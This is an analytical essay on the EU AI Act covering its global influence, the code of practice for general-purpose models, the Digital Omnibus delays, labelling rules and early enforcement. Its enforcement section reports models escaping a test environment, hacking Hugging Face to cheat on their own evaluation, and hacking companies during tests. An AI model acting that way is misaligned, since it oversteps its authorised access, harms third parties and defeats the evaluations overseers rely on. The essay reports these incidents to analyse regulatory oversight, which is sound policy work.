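In *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, published by CEPA in late 2025, Allison and Rugova wrote that the need for innovation and a "Washington Pull" were drawing Europe itself towards the more permissive American approach. If they are right, the EU will have fewer strict rules for other countries to copy.

Their main evidence was the Digital Omnibus, which had just proposed to delay parts of the Act, and the American reaction to it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that the changes did not go far enough and that relief from US tariffs on steel and aluminium would depend on further changes. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had directed diplomats to lobby against the EU's digital rules, and the US government had reportedly considered sanctions on European officials who helped draft them.

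These threats were real, but they were aimed mainly at laws other than the AI Act. Allison and Rugova themselves report that Lutnick wanted the EU to scale back the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large technology platforms. The Omnibus softened the AI Act but left both of those laws alone. The day before the Omnibus was released, the Commission opened three investigations into cloud services under the Digital Markets Act.

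That pattern suggests that domestic reasons, such as late standards and worries about competitiveness, did more to delay the AI Act than tariffs did. American pressure may still have contributed. Crum wrote in August 2025 that this pressure and similar signals from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider a pause. Allison and Rugova left open how much of the change came from inside Europe.

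CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect losing steam* (2026), by Jack Galloway and Echikson, shows more clearly what American pressure can do outside the EU. It describes how countries backed away from rules similar to the Digital Markets Act. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, retreated from a campaign promise to regulate platforms, and his government has refused to advance a weaker bill for fear of damaging trade with the US. Britain passed a law inspired by the EU's, but its regulator then accepted non-binding commitments from Apple and Google.

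Although this does not directly concern AI law, it shows that the US can discourage another country from copying the EU, and that a country can copy an EU law and then barely use it. Counting the AI laws modelled on the Act could therefore overstate or understate the EU's influence.

### What companies outside the EU do

Bologa counted laws and bills. If an Ohio software company applied the Act to all its products tomorrow, her survey would not register it.

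A 2026 analysis by the Thomson Reuters Foundation found that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari's Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. American companies were the largest national group, at 35% of the non-EU total, and one in five US information technology firms in the data mentioned the Act.

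However, the 47% is a share of a small group. Of the 2,973 companies in the data, 13% had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, referred to the Act. Roughly 96 of these 205 were based outside the EU, which is about 3% of the sample.

Hajdari's article also states that these non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. But being based outside the EU doesn't by itself exempt a company, because the Act covers any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU, as the same article explains. Many of the American firms citing the Act have a large European business. Some may apply its rules worldwide, while others may only be preparing to comply in Europe, and the percentages don't distinguish between these groups.

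The data come from public disclosures and survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. They therefore cannot show what a company does in practice. Only 12.4% of the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how the review would operate.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, draws a stronger conclusion from the same data. It argues that global companies may find it too complex and risky to run separate AI governance systems for different markets, and so adopt the Act as their benchmark. This may well happen with internal policies. But the article also notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU rules by changing only their European services, as the theory predicts when a product is easy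 to divide by market.

Engler worked through that problem in 2022, while the Act was still a draft. His Brookings article predicted a limited effect that would vary with the kind of product:

- **AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices: a strong effect, because factories save money by making one version. Foreign companies and governments would have a say through international standards bodies.
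- **AI in international platforms**, such as LinkedIn's job recommendations: a strong effect, because the system learns from users everywhere and is hard to split by country.
- **Local or custom-built software**, such as a CV-screening model for one employer: a weak effect, because developers already build separate models and could skip the expensive steps outside the EU.
- **Chatbots on websites**: worldwide disclosure that the user is talking to a machine, because adding a notice costs almost nothing.

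Most of this remains untested. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, so chatbot notices will provide the first evidence. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, and companies have little reason to adopt them worldwide before the EU requires them.

The de facto effect may be strongest for general-purpose models, which became important only after Engler wrote. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so a company's safety tests for the EU will often cover the model it sells everywhere. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice to keep access to the European market. A company can still take Bertuzzi's last option and withhold a model from Europe.

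Bologa was right that few governments had copied the Act, and the end of Canada's bill strengthens her case. The large economies in her survey have mostly chosen lighter or narrower rules, so the Act is not spreading into other countries' laws as the GDPR did. Charles Mok's *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) is more cautious, finding the effect "not as apparent as before". That wording fits the evidence better than declaring the effect over, because the half of Bertuzzi's test that concerns companies can't be assessed until the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

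## General-purpose AI models and enforcement

The high-risk rules are still a year away, but the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Its actions since then are the first real evidence of whether the doubts about enforcement published in Bandwidth are justified. Those doubts go back to 2023, when Lanzavecchia warned that the technology would outpace regulators.

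### ChatGPT and the 2021 draft

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by use, but the same ChatGPT model can write a school essay or help a hospital triage patients. In his article for CEPA, Lanzavecchia classified ChatGPT as general-purpose AI and expected companies that built it into high-risk products to face the regulatory hurdles.

Under that approach, a small firm selling hospital software would have to answer for the training data and errors of a model it had not built and could not inspect. The approach also misses harms outside high-risk fields such as health care and banking. Lanzavecchia wrote that when someone asked ChatGPT why pharmaceutical companies wanted to control the world, it produced text worthy of a QAnon channel.

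Parliament responded by putting duties on the model's maker as well. Bertuzzi, writing for CEPA as Parliament voted in June 2023, reported that members had agreed on specific obligations for "ChatGPT-type services", including publishing a detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. Authors and artists could then see whether companies had used their work, and might eventually seek payment.

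In Bertuzzi's article, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, feared that Parliament's version would slow AI's progress and wanted innovation at the core of the law. Its complaint was about the text as a whole, and the article quotes no specific objection to the copyright summary.

Article 53 of the final Act instead requires a summary of all the content used for training, whether or not copyright protects it, so companies don't have to work out which of billions of web pages are protected. But the Commission's template requires only the main sources, such as large datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, not a list of works. A photographer can learn that a company scraped a picture-sharing site, but not whether it used a particular photograph.

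### What model providers must do

Every provider must keep documentation about its model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for it, and companies that build on the model need it to understand what they are using. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin says model developers have a "particular responsibility" here because so many other products depend on their work.

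The Act exempts free, open-source models from most of this paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Companies building high-risk systems on open-source models told Hacker and colleagues that they struggled to get the information they needed, and the exemption may be one reason. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The extra duties for systemic-risk models concern harms that could spread widely. The Commission's list, which Fortune (2026) quotes, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce such risks. It does not specify how, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* points out, so the code of practice provides that detail.

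### The code of practice

The EU published the code on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties took effect. It has three chapters:

- **Transparency**, for all providers: how to document a model for the AI Office and for companies that build on it.
- **Copyright**, for all providers: keep a copyright policy, avoid crawling pirated material and respect website owners' refusals to let companies mine their content.
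- **Safety and security**, for providers of systemic-risk models only: how to assess risks, reduce them, protect the model and report serious incidents.

An earlier CEPA survey of national and international approaches to AI called the Act "hard law". The duties on model providers fit that description, but the code is voluntary, and its safety chapter leaves companies a lot of discretion. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the final version had less detail than earlier drafts on what a company's risk framework should contain and relied more on general principles. The chapter's drafters, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" but acknowledged difficult trade-offs.

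Flexibility is sensible when nobody knows the best way to test a new model. But it also makes a breach harder to prove, because each company sets many of the limits the AI Office will judge it by.

Signing the code of practice benefits a company less than following a harmonised standard would. According to Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but not a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act and must show another way that it meets them.

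Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the code of practice in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

CEPA's listing summarizes the August 2026 Bandwidth article *What Counts as Safe AI?* as saying that governments struggle to agree on AI safety standards, and that companies and customers are moving ahead without them. That is a fair description of the world as a whole, but the EU has an agreed document, and most of the leading Western developers have signed it.

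### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council altered it before adopting it. The table compares the main changes.

| | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Omnibus as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list | 2 August 2026 | Once standards are ready, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
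| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Once standards are ready, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Older generative systems must mark their output | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Registration of listed systems that the provider considers exempt | Required | Dropped | Required |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |

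The dispute over registration concerned the Article 6(3) exemption for listed systems that perform only a limited task. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify and must then register them in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement and let providers keep their reasoning on file. This would have saved some paperwork on systems that pose little risk if the provider is right. But regulators would not have known which providers had claimed the exemption, so they would have had no easy way to find the ones that were wrong. Parliament and the Council were right to keep the requirement.

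The Omnibus left the existing bans in force and added one. It also gave the AI Office supervision of most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

There is a good practical case for the delay, since the standards weren't ready and neither were many of the national bodies that oversee assessment. If the rules had applied in August 2026, a face-recognition company might have struggled to find the outside assessor it needed. Fixed dates also give companies more certainty than the Commission's plan, which tied the deadline to when the standards appeared.

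The case against the delay is that employers, schools and banks already use these systems. A job applicant rejected by a CV-ranking tool in 2027 will not have the Act's protections on data quality and human oversight. Some public bodies and companies will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but that duty now also starts on 2 December 2027. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is collecting comments on the template for these assessments until January 2027.

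Data protection and discrimination law still apply to hiring tools in the interim, so "unsupervised" is too strong a word. But Article 111 extends the effect of the delay beyond 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore sell it to private employers for years without meeting the requirements. The late standards justify moving the start date, but they are a weaker reason for exempting products launched during the extra 16 months.

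### Labels on AI content

The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, and Bologa criticised them a month later in *AI's Rubberstamp*, published by CEPA. Her main objection was to watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's choice of words. For example, a system might be set to prefer "start" to "begin" where either would fit. Over a long passage, these small preferences form a pattern that software can detect.

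Bologa accepted that watermarks don't make text worse. Google tested its watermark on almost 20 million Gemini responses, and users rated the watermarked answers just as highly. She objected that a watermark shows only that a model was probably involved. An analyst who is not a native English speaker might spend a week on research, build the argument, and then ask AI to make the prose sound natural. The watermark would look the same as one on a report that AI wrote from scratch, and an employer might conclude that the analyst had cheated.

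This is a good argument against treating a watermark as proof of cheating, but the Act doesn't require that. It requires providers to make AI output detectable, except when a tool only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user wrote. A grammar checker could qualify for this exception. A chatbot that both corrects and composes text is harder to fit into it, so text from Bologa's analyst could still carry a watermark.

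Her summary of the law is less reliable. She wrote that companies must mark AI-generated content and deepfakes on matters of public interest, and that human review is the only exception. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that those who publish the content face two separate rules. Deepfakes need a label whatever their subject, while the public-interest test and the exception for human review apply only to text.

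| Published content | Visible label? |
|---|---|
| Deepfake video of a politician | Yes |
| Deepfake of a model in a perfume advertisement | Yes |
| AI-written article on vaccine safety that nobody reviewed | Yes |
| The same article after an editor reviewed it and took responsibility | No |
| AI-drafted advertising copy for shoes | Usually no |

The analyst would therefore not have to label a report she had reviewed and taken responsibility for. Bologa saw more value in marking fake recordings, cloned voices and fabricated photographs, because people may believe the events in them happened. The Act's rules on visible labels are strictest for such material.

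### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model and require access to it.
3. It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a company for breaking the rules, and also for refusing a request or giving misleading answers.

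The first test of enforcement came in July 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how the models used an unpatched flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

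*Cybersecurity — Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands*, a Bandwidth piece in CEPA's August listing, warned that a rush to judgment over the Hugging Face hack could cripple cyber defence.

The Commission used its first power within the month, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Bologa had expected the EU to postpone the model rules, but the Commission was now using its powers under them.

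In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in public in response to specific incidents. Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced", but this was an exaggeration because the high-risk rules had not begun to apply.

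The Commission then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Bertuzzi covered in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to a summary of his article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

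By 6 December the EU was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened a formal investigation. It could open one before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models were undergoing tests. However, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and it would be of little help for a model already on sale. Ilves's point about Mythos raises the same problem. If the duties begin only at release, the Commission has the least power over a model before release, when its developer is also least familiar with it.

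Incident reporting has a similar gap. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting: If We're Lucky* suggests that the Act may not always require such reports. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in at a software platform may not qualify. The safety chapter of the code of practice explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed that chapter, so the voluntary code may impose a stricter reporting duty on them in this case than the Act does.

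The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, about one for each company that received a request in August. Checking the companies' replies is harder than reading them, because it requires running tests on models that large teams built, and sometimes on models the public has never used.

In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, such as those about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market.

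The Commission has gone four months without opening a formal case, which is in line with its pace under the Digital Services Act. It opened its first formal proceedings under that act, against X, about four months after the duties on the largest platforms began, and fined the company two years later. At the same pace, an AI case opened this month would lead to a fine in late 2028, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have replaced the models involved several times.
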